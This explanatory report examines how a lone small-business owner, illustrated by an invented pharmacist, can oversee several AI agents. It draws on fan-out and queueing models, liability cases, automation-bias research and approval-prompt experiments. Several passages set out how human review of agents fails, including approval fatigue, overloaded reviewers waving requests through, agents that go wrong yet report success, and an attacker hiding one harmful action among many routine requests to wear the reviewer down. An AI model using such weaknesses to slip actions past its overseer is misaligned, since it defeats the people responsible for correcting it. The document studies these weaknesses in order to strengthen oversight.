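# Oversight of AI agents in small firms without compliance staff or a second reviewer

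## What it means for one person to oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, files, payments or databases. A chatbot can draft a letter for a person to send, while an agent can also find the address, send the letter and file a copy. Overseeing agents means deciding what they may do, checking what they propose or have done, and correcting mistakes. Several people share this work in a large company, but in a very small firm it usually falls to the owner. The owner is then the sole overseer, the one person who instructs the agents, approves their actions and checks their results.

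In an invented example, the owner of an independent pharmacy is its only pharmacist. She runs four AI agents, one each to handle refill requests, order from suppliers, file insurance claims and answer patients' messages. She has no compliance staff, and nobody else looks at what the agents do. She also has to check prescriptions and serve customers, so the agents get whatever attention is left over.

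### How an agent carries out a task

Most current agents are built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example for a stock count, the software looks up the answer and adds it to the text the model works from next. This is called a tool call. An agent makes one tool call after another until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

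Suppose that on Monday evening the owner tells the ordering agent to bring the regular medicines back up to two weeks' supply and spend no more than $4,000. The agent first draws up a plan to compare stock with recent dispensing, list the shortfalls, find prices and place the order. It then starts making tool calls, getting counts from the stock database, usage rates from the dispensing records and prices from the wholesaler's catalogue. It finds that the pharmacy is twelve bottles short of metformin, a common diabetes drug, and fills in and submits the wholesaler's form. The owner receives an order confirmation and a short summary.

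Suppose the wholesaler sells this metformin in cases of twelve bottles, and the agent has entered 12 in a box that counts cases. The pharmacy has bought 144 bottles, which at $8 each cost $1,152 instead of $96. The whole order is still under the limit, no error message appears, and the summary reads "12 metformin ordered".

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes agents as able to store a memory of past interactions in order to improve. This helps the overseer when an agent stores the right pack size for a product, because it will order correctly from then on, but an agent that stores the wrong size will repeat the mistake the next time it orders.

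### Where the owner can step in

She can first guard against mistakes before the agent runs, by setting permissions for which accounts it can open, which suppliers it can use, and how much it can spend. These permissions apply even while she is busy with something else, which is very useful for someone in her position. But they only stop the kinds of mistake she anticipated. The $4,000 limit would have blocked a $40,000 order, but not the 144 bottles.

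Small firms also seem to neglect permissions. In an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms, only 13 percent regularly reviewed their staff's access to information systems (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, 2026). The question was about staff, not agents, but a firm that never reviews its employees' access probably doesn't review its software's access either.

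The next chance is an approval gate, where an agent stops until a person allows or refuses its next action. Here the agent would show the owner the completed order and wait. How well this works depends largely on what the screen shows. She would probably approve a line reading "12 metformin", but she might stop if she saw the price of $1,152 beside it. Each gate also takes some of her time and can contribute to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests, most of them harmless.

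She can also watch the agent's tool calls as they appear and interrupt when one looks wrong. This is the least practical option for a pharmacist, because the agent may submit the order within seconds, while she is explaining an inhaler to someone, and she has three other agents to watch. A stop button is still useful when something has visibly gone wrong.

The owner's remaining option is to check afterwards, by reading the agent's log or comparing the order with the delivery and the bank statement. This works well enough in the metformin case, since 144 bottles are hard to overlook and the wholesaler may take the surplus back. It works badly for the agent that answers patients. If that agent tells a patient to take double the prescribed dose and the owner reads the log on Friday, she learns of the mistake after the patient has swallowed the tablets. So nearly all useful oversight of irreversible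 actions has to happen before they take effect.

### Four jobs held by one person

In a larger firm running the same ordering agent, an operator would write the instructions and start the task. A reviewer who did not write the instructions would approve the order. A compliance officer would work out which rules apply, decide what the agent may never do, and keep the records that a regulator might ask for. Some months later, an auditor uninvolved in this work would sample the orders and check, among other things, whether the reviewer had actually examined them before approving them.

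The pharmacy's owner does all four jobs. This takes up her time, and it also removes a safeguard, because one job serves as a check on another only when different people do them. If the owner wrongly believes that metformin comes in single bottles, she brings that mistake to writing the instruction, approving the order and reading the log. Accountants guard against this with separation of duties, which means dividing a transaction among people so that no one can authorise, carry out and record it alone. A sole overseer cannot fully separate these duties. She also has no one to cover for her, so when she is ill, the agents either stop or run with nobody watching.

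She does, however, know her stock and her patients far better than a head-office auditor would. If she actually checks a refill request, she may well notice that it looks wrong for a particular person when a reviewer with a checklist would let it pass.

### How many small firms use agents

Official statistics contain a good deal about AI in general but very little about agents, and several of them leave out the smallest firms. In the European Union, 20 percent of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent the year before, according to figures from the EU's statistics agency in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). A pharmacy with one pharmacist and a couple of assistants falls below that threshold. The OECD (2026) reported nearly the same share across its member countries, with 20.2 percent of firms using AI in 2025, up from 14.2 percent in 2024. For small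 firms, normally those with 10 to 49 employees, Bianchini and colleagues cite an official figure of 17.4 percent in 2025, up from 7.1 percent in 2023. Large firms were almost 35 percentage points ahead, and the gap had widened.

American figures cover smaller firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers December 2025 to early May 2026, when between 17 and 20 percent of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks. The share was under 20 percent among firms with four or fewer employees and 37 percent among firms with at least 250. In retail, which includes pharmacies, it was around 14 percent. Over those months, use rose among firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts data from the same survey, shows that roughly a fifth of the smallest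 firms reported using AI by 9 August.

The older, lower percentages are not comparable with the newer ones because in November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The survey also covers only businesses with employees, so it excludes owners who work entirely alone, perhaps the clearest example of a sole overseer. About 10 percent of the firms asked to complete the latest supplement replied (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

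These headline figures do not separate firms that run agents from firms that only use a chatbot to edit emails. The closest available count of agents is from an OECD survey by Bianchini and colleagues, which ran from late 2025 into early 2026. Firms were asked for their most advanced kind of AI tool, and 3.6 percent of 1,240 responses reported agents, mainly for multi-step work such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. The survey covers the right kind of business, since about three quarters of all respondents were self-employed or had fewer than ten employees. But the sample is not representative. Online platforms sent the questionnaire to firms that already traded on them, and about three quarters of the responses on AI tools came from Japan. The share of respondents using any AI was 61 percent, far above the official figures. The 3.6 percent was therefore probably too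 high for small firms in general at the time, though it may be too low by now. The data support only a rough estimate of a few firms in every hundred.

The pharmacy is also unusual in how widely it uses AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Hill (2026), in *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI*, describes founders managing whole teams of agents, and Mukherjee (2026), in *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory*, addresses people who run a business alone. These press articles show that the arrangement exists, but not how common it is.

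### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

A firm is generally responsible for what its AI agent tells customers. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could fly first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him.

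Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

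Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot's statements were accurate. He did not set out what reasonable care would have required, so a pharmacist checking four agents between customers cannot learn from the decision how much checking is enough. The case is also a limited guide because a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, the chatbot only answered questions, and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of software it was.

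Later rulings mostly point the same way. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. Schneier and Sanders welcome the ruling but acknowledge that it may not stand. A Chinese court of first instance went the other way, according to City News Service. A chatbot had promised a user 100,000 yuan if its information proved wrong. The information was wrong, but the court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding expression of intent. However, the defendant was the chatbot's developer, not a shop using the chatbot to serve its own customers, so the pharmacy can take little reassurance from the case.

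Regulators have been more direct than the courts about who is responsible for an AI agent. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells firms that use agents for customer queries and refunds that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee. Lewis Silkin points out that this holds even when another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes. New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position on 18 November 2026. A small firm whose chatbot promises a refund policy that the firm does not offer can be responsible for that promise under existing fair trading law, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). For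 the pharmacy, this means the owner is still responsible for what the message agent tells patients, even though she bought it from a software company. She may have a claim against the supplier, depending on her contract, but the patient can still hold her responsible.

### What counts as reliable

The owner answers for the agents, so it matters how reliable her oversight is. Reliability here means, first, the share of harmful actions she stops before they take effect, whether a permission blocks them or she refuses them herself. For actions that reach her, this depends on her miss rate, the share of faulty or dangerous ones she lets through. The second measure is how far the damage spreads before she notices the actions she missed.

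How long a missed fault goes unnoticed can matter more than how many faults the owner misses. Take an invented example in which the agents produce ten faults a month, and each fault that gets through causes one bad action a day until somebody notices. An owner who misses 10 percent of faults lets one through, and if she finds it only when she does the monthly accounts, it has caused about 30 bad actions. An owner who misses 30 percent lets three through, but if she finds each within two days, they cause only six bad actions in total. Real faults are less regular, and some spread from one agent to another. For example, if the refill agent records the wrong quantity, the claims agent may bill an insurer for it.

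The arithmetic fails for harm that cannot be undone. Finding a mistake quickly helps a lot with a wrong order or a wrong claim but very little with a wrong dose, so for the message agent, almost all that matters is the miss rate. An owner could get a miss rate of zero by refusing every request, but her agents would then be useless, so any test of reliability has to hold within the time she can really spare each day. She also can't easily judge her own miss rate, because the mistakes she remembers are the ones she caught.

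## How many agents one person can supervise

How many agents the pharmacy's owner can supervise depends on how often each one needs her attention and for how long. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed, because they wanted one operator to run several machines. They use two measures: neglect time, which is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs each time to get it working acceptably again.

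Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two in a formula for what they call fan-out, the number of machines one person can run:

agents per person = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose each of the pharmacy's agents works well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the owner's attention. Each cycle lasts 24 minutes, so she could supervise 24 / 4 = 6 agents if she did nothing else all day. If prescriptions and customers take half her time, she has 12 minutes per cycle for supervision. That is enough for three agents, but she has four, which need 16 minutes.

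Most researchers assume a full-time operator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who oversee an agent while pursuing their own goals, which is closer to the owner's position.

The formula also assumes that all the machines are identical. For a mixed group, the owner can add up the share of her time that each agent takes. A message agent that needs one minute of her attention after every five minutes of work takes a sixth of her time, while an ordering agent that needs ten minutes once in an eight-hour day takes about 2 percent.

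### Why six is too many

To reach six, every agent would have to need the owner at the exact moment she finished with the last one. In practice two or three will need her together, and some will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

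If the agents wait 4 minutes on average, the number one person can supervise falls from 6 to 3.5. An owner who spends half their time on this could then supervise fewer than two.

Switching between agents also takes time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divide interaction time into choosing which machine to attend to, recalling what it was doing, working out what it needs and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer as the number of machines grows, so a check that takes 4 minutes with one agent will probably take longer with six. When the pharmacist returns to her screen after discussing someone's blood pressure, she also has to remember what she told the claims agent that morning.

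Waiting times climb steeply as a person approaches full load. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × variability × average time per task

Load is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up, and the variability factor is higher when some tasks take far longer than others. For 4-minute tasks that arrive at random and have a variability factor of 1, the average wait is 4 minutes at 50 percent load, 16 minutes at 80 percent and 36 minutes at 90 percent. At full load, the line grows without limit. An agent that stops while it waits creates no new work, so waits are shorter than these figures, but patients keep sending messages even when the owner is behind.

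Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. An owner who did nothing but supervise could stay under that limit with four agents, which would occupy her for 16 minutes in every 24, or 67 percent of the time. An owner with half her time available could take on two. Both answers depend on the invented figures of 20 and 4 minutes, so an owner would have to time her own agents before relying on either answer.

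An agent can make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average time the owner spends on each one. Suppose six insurance claims an hour reach her at random, and each takes her 6 minutes by hand. With an agent, she checks each claim in 2 minutes, but one in ten contains an error that she misses and later spends 30 minutes fixing. Her average time per claim drops from 6 minutes to 5. But by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the average wait rises from 4.5 minutes to 10.6, because an occasional 32-minute claim delays every claim behind it.

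Their model also predicts that an overloaded reviewer will check less. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so as the line lengthens it becomes rational to pass more of the low-risk and medium-risk drafts unread and to spend less time on the risky ones. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it is easy to picture in a busy pharmacy. The owner may not notice that she is overloaded, because she has cleared the backlog by barely looking at the drafts.

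*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a problem it calls oversight saturation. Agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow, and the activity compounds with each agent added. Reviews can become less careful long before a failure gets through. The report recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer. To see whether a reviewer is near the limit, a firm can track how long requests wait, how many the reviewer approves in an hour, how long each review takes and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches. Above the limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A firm with only one available reviewer can't add more, but that person can still pause an agent, such as the one that handles ordering, on a busy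 day.

### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and the same controls. The least capable robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off and carried on, and the most capable could detect nearby obstacles and plan a route around them. They measured the average number of robots in motion at once.

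| Type of robot | Average number moving, dense obstacles (35%) | Average number moving, sparser obstacles (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The range from one or two robots to nine suggests that there is no single human limit. The number one person can supervise depends heavily on the machine and the task, and also on the screen. When Olsen and Wood used a lower-resolution display that made people scroll around the maze, the effort per interaction rose by 25 to 46 percent.

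They first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The figures were much too high because people didn't trust the robot, so they stepped in before it failed and set it shorter tasks than it could manage. A pharmacist who distrusts her message agent will also check it more often than such a test would suggest is necessary, and she may well be right to. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a model in *Fan-Out Revisited* that they report is more accurate than earlier models, which commonly rely on neglect time.

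The drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell is more sobering, because most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed. Twelve people, nine of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while the operator solved its problem, 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one.

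With the waits included, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on how much help the computer gave. The 36 percent drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but people using it became so absorbed in tidying the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

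Cummings and Mitchell calculated these capacities rather than observed them, because everyone had four drones and only three people used each version. They warn against generalising the numbers. The long delays from unnoticed problems still matter for the pharmacy, because the original formula is based on the assumption that the operator knows when a machine needs her.

### From robots to software agents

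The owner of a small firm can think properly about only one problem at a time, so requests from her agents will line up, and she will lose time whenever she switches between them.

The biggest difference is that a stuck robot visibly stops, while a software agent that has gone wrong may carry on and report success, so the owner has to decide for herself when to check it. The agent that ordered 144 bottles of metformin, for example, never signalled that its neglect time was over.

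Checking is also a larger part of the pharmacist's job than of the robot operator's. The operator can see on a map whether a robot has reached its goal, but the pharmacist may have to read what an agent wrote and compare it with a patient's record. Agents write much faster than she can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 5 for an average adult reader. The pharmacy's agents also depend on each other more than the robots did, since a mistake by the refill agent can lead to a mistake by the claims agent.

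The owner's job is easier than a drone operator's in one respect, because a supplier order can usually wait until lunch, while a drone that waits too long may fly into danger. But a message from a patient with chest pain is urgent, so she should worry more about which agent is waiting than about the average wait.

Recent studies of software agents mostly measure how many agents people run, not how many they can check. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three coding sessions at once. All 14 described extra work in keeping track of the sessions, and some found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

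The same team then gave 16 developers two sets of programming tasks, with 20 minutes for each. For one set, they had a planning tool and a dashboard that flagged agents needing attention. The average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 without these aids to 3.25 with them, and developers completed 63 percent more tasks per minute. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of success in redirecting an agent improved significantly. The developers worked in short sessions and did not have to review the finished code, so a pharmacist who must check every dose should probably expect to manage fewer agents.

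Usage data from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, cover far more people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in the week before 11 June 2026, 67 percent of users with organisational accounts and 64 percent of individual users never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, almost 29 percent had five or more running at some point. The data do not measure how carefully anyone checked the results.

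The choice of agent may matter as much as the number of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. If the pharmacy handled 100 refill requests a day at 4 minutes per review, the owner would spend almost 40 more minutes a day reviewing with the first system than with the second. She could not have predicted this from the accuracy figures, so there is good reason to ask a supplier how much human review its accuracy claims assume.

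### Fatigue from overseeing AI

The owner pays less reliable attention when she is tired, which all these calculations ignore. The best-known evidence on fatigue is a January 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2026), which describes the survey, defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and links it to intensive oversight in particular.

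Fourteen percent of respondents who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The share was 26 percent in marketing, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent in management, ITPro reports. Workers with up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those with four or more reported a sharp drop, according to Fortune (2026). The newsletter *AI Brain Fry* describes the drop as starting at "3 or more" tools, so the turning point is probably three, give or take one.

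The survey doesn't show that the pharmacist's fourth agent is one too many, because it counted tools rather than agents. A person can use four chatbots without overseeing any agents, or run ten agents inside one tool. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it also cannot establish whether extra tools lowered productivity or whether people who were already struggling had started using more of them. The brain-fry question asked only whether respondents had ever had the experience, so one bad afternoon counts the same as months of exhaustion. Every respondent worked for a large company, where someone else can usually take over for an hour.

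The BCG survey's reliance on self-reported productivity is a particular weakness because people seem to be poor judges of their own oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They caught defects far more often on some tasks than on others, but were about equally confident on all of them. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that overseeing AI tires some people, but weak evidence for any particular number of agents. If people also catch fewer defects as a long session goes on, the number one person can supervise would be lower still.

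### Agents that work longer unaided

Users are giving agents longer jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that 2.1 percent of active individual Codex users in December 2025 set at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6 percent. The paper used an AI classifier to estimate how long the tasks would have taken.

Agents that can work longer on their own don't necessarily let the owner supervise more of them, because longer runs leave more to check. If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of her time, the fan-out formula gives (20 + 4) / 4 = 6 agents. If each could work for 120 minutes and still needed only 4 minutes, she could supervise (120 + 4) / 4 = 31. But if checking two hours of work takes 24 minutes, the number is again (120 + 24) / 24 = 6.

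Olsen and Goodrich warned that neglect time and interaction effort are not independent. In the maze experiments, the more capable robots ran longer without needing noticeably more effort from the operator each time. But the operator did not need to know how a robot had reached its target, whereas the pharmacist needs to know how an agent arrived at a dose. If the agent misread a record at nine o'clock, all the work it had based on that record by eleven may be wrong too.

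There is little research on this harder kind of checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, found that they delegated fairly small tasks, which made watching the agent live optional and reviewing its work afterwards easier. The study leaves longer and more complex tasks to future research.

A supervisor can check long work faster by checking it less thoroughly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect. The pharmacy's owner could make the same mistake by confirming that all fifty refill requests went through without comparing any dose with its prescription. If she keeps each check to 4 minutes as the work behind it grows, the formula will still give a limit of 31 agents, but she will probably miss a larger share of errors.

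Longer runs between checks help when the owner can check the work quickly and reliably. She can compare a week of supplier orders with the delivery notes and the bank statement in a few minutes, and a spending limit reduces how often she has to attend to the ordering agent. Fifty replies to patients can't be checked against a total in the same way, so she would have to read each one. She could reasonably leave the ordering agent alone for days, but doing the same with the message agent would save her time only if she stopped reading its replies.

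## Why repeated approvals stop catching errors

Even if the pharmacy's owner finds the time to answer every request her agents send, she will let some faulty ones through, and probably a larger share as the day goes on. Approval fatigue is part of the reason, but rare faults are also easier to miss than common ones, and people tend to accept what a machine suggests.

### Attention, rarity and trust

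People who watch for a rare problem get worse at noticing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to people who monitor an AI system and step in only for exceptions, citing Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on vigilance. A visible failure can make a reviewer more alert, though perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, people found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop may be smaller. Participants who missed a hidden defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases.

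Rarity works differently, by raising the amount of evidence a reviewer wants before she stops a request. If nearly every request is harmless, most of her suspicions turn out to be wrong, and each one takes time to check. She learns to wait for stronger signs of trouble and misses faults that look only slightly odd. Dispensing errors are rare in this sense. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (2026) describes error rates that "can exceed 1%", which still leaves dozens of correct items for every wrong one.

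Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. So expertise helps, but the pharmacist can't count on it to catch an error from an agent that has been right all month.

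Automation bias also gets stronger as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), and explanations from the AI don't reliably reduce it. The owner is therefore more likely to defer on a dose calculation than on a bottle count. People can also make the opposite mistake and stop trusting a system after seeing it err, even if it still does better than a human would. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* calls this algorithmic aversion.

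### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, ran the largest experiment on approval prompts. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an AI classifier would check these commands instead, unless the user chose otherwise, and reported the experiment to support the change. The new default covers the individual and team plans that a small firm would probably buy.

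Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

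The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier stopped 937 of them (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how many times the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

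Putting a tester behind the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Because the testers missed about 83 percent even early on, fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. Many testers probably arrived with the habit of approving prompts without checking them.

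Chance alone would move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way, so the experiment's design is a bigger concern than its sample size. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people at different points and doesn't show that individuals got worse as they tired. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in the post that announced it. A pharmacist can't treat 13.6 percent as a forecast of her own catch rate, but these weaknesses don't plausibly explain the whole gap between the testers and the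 classifier.

People appear to read some approval requests much more carefully than others, according to Anthropic's usage data. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Some rejected plans will reflect changes of mind rather than errors caught, but users who reject that many plans are at least reading them.

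Many users also turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. If the owner's software offers to stop asking about refills because she has approved the last hundred, those approvals are weak evidence that she wants it to stop.

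### Pharmacists checking for errors

Pharmacists did much better when checking was their whole task. For a doctoral thesis, *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety*, Family (2013) asked 104 community pharmacists to do the final accuracy check on 50 dispensed items, in two sets of 25. Five items contained a planted error, such as the wrong strength or directions. On average, the pharmacists found 82.6 percent of the errors, and 35 percent of the pharmacists found all five.

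Family expected extra mental load and interruptions to make checking worse. One group had to remember six two-digit numbers while checking, and another was interrupted six times in each set by phone calls and people at the door. Neither condition significantly changed how many errors participants found. Many participants could not repeat the numbers afterwards, so they may have ignored the memory task. Higher self-reported mental workload was associated with more missed errors only among the 93 pharmacy students who took the same test, and only in their first set.

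But the pharmacists got worse with repetition. They found 87.0 percent of the errors in the first set and 77.7 percent in the second. They also finished the second set about three minutes faster. The students improved from 72.1 to 80.1 percent, so the second set was probably not harder. Family measured separately how well people could tell wrong items from right ones and how much evidence they wanted before reporting an error. The pharmacists' ability to tell the difference did not change measurably, but they wanted more evidence in the second set. Family also found tentative signs that they had become less engaged, which fits a repetitive task they already knew well.

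The pharmacists rarely missed a wrong medicine in the box, but they missed many errors in the text on the label. One label for pethidine, a strong opioid, told the patient to take the tablets four times a day when the prescription said every four hours. The pharmacists who checked it missed the error 30 percent of the time. This is a bad sign for overseeing agents, since an agent gives the owner only text to check, without physical cues such as a box that feels the wrong size.

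Differences between the two tasks help explain why the pharmacists caught 82.6 percent and Anthropic's testers 13.6 percent. The pharmacists were looking for errors and had about a minute for each item, while the prompts interrupted testers who were trying to finish something else. One in ten of the pharmacists' items was also wrong, far more than they would normally see. In a small pilot study, Family compared error rates of 10 and 24 percent and found no difference in detection, although an earlier study of psychology students had found one. Both rates are too high to show how well people detect errors when only one item in a hundred or a thousand is wrong.

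The owner resembles Family's pharmacists when she sits down to check a batch of refills, but she is closer to Anthropic's testers when a request appears on her screen while she is serving someone.

### When more requests let more harm through

If each approval request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about every action could be less safe than asking about fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this idea. In the model, a program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to a person, so lowering the threshold sends that person more requests.

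The reviewer in the model is perfect at first and starts to tire after a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), with a minimum of 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. By the 45th request, reliability has fallen to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so the reviewer misses four in ten dangerous actions. From the 65th request onwards, reliability stays at 0.2.

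A harmful action can go through because the program didn't request approval or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more requests lets fewer harmful actions skip review, but it also tires the reviewer, so total harm is lowest at an intermediate number of requests. Turan ran this model on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for approval | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
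|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. If capacity was 25 and the program sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time. If it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

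Turan measured none of this in people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and a middle optimum follows fairly directly from it. The reviewers whose labels Turan compared were AI personas, such as a cautious one and a pragmatic one, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The labels used to score the model were one person's judgment. The formula also has no term for rest, so taking a break does not reduce a reviewer's modeled fatigue.

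Anthropic's later experiment also found a decline, but its testers began at about 17 percent rather than 100 percent. Cutting the number of requests can keep a reviewer from becoming careless, but it won't do much for someone who already wasn't reading them.

Harmful approvals at a pharmacy could add up over a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner answers 120 requests a day for 250 days and one in 500 is harmful. She would see 60 harmful requests among 30,000. If she caught 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about 8 and approve 52. If she caught 82.6 percent, as Family's pharmacists did, she would stop about 50 and approve 10. Nobody has measured the catch rate of a pharmacist with four agents, and it could lie outside that range.

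### How agents wear down their overseers

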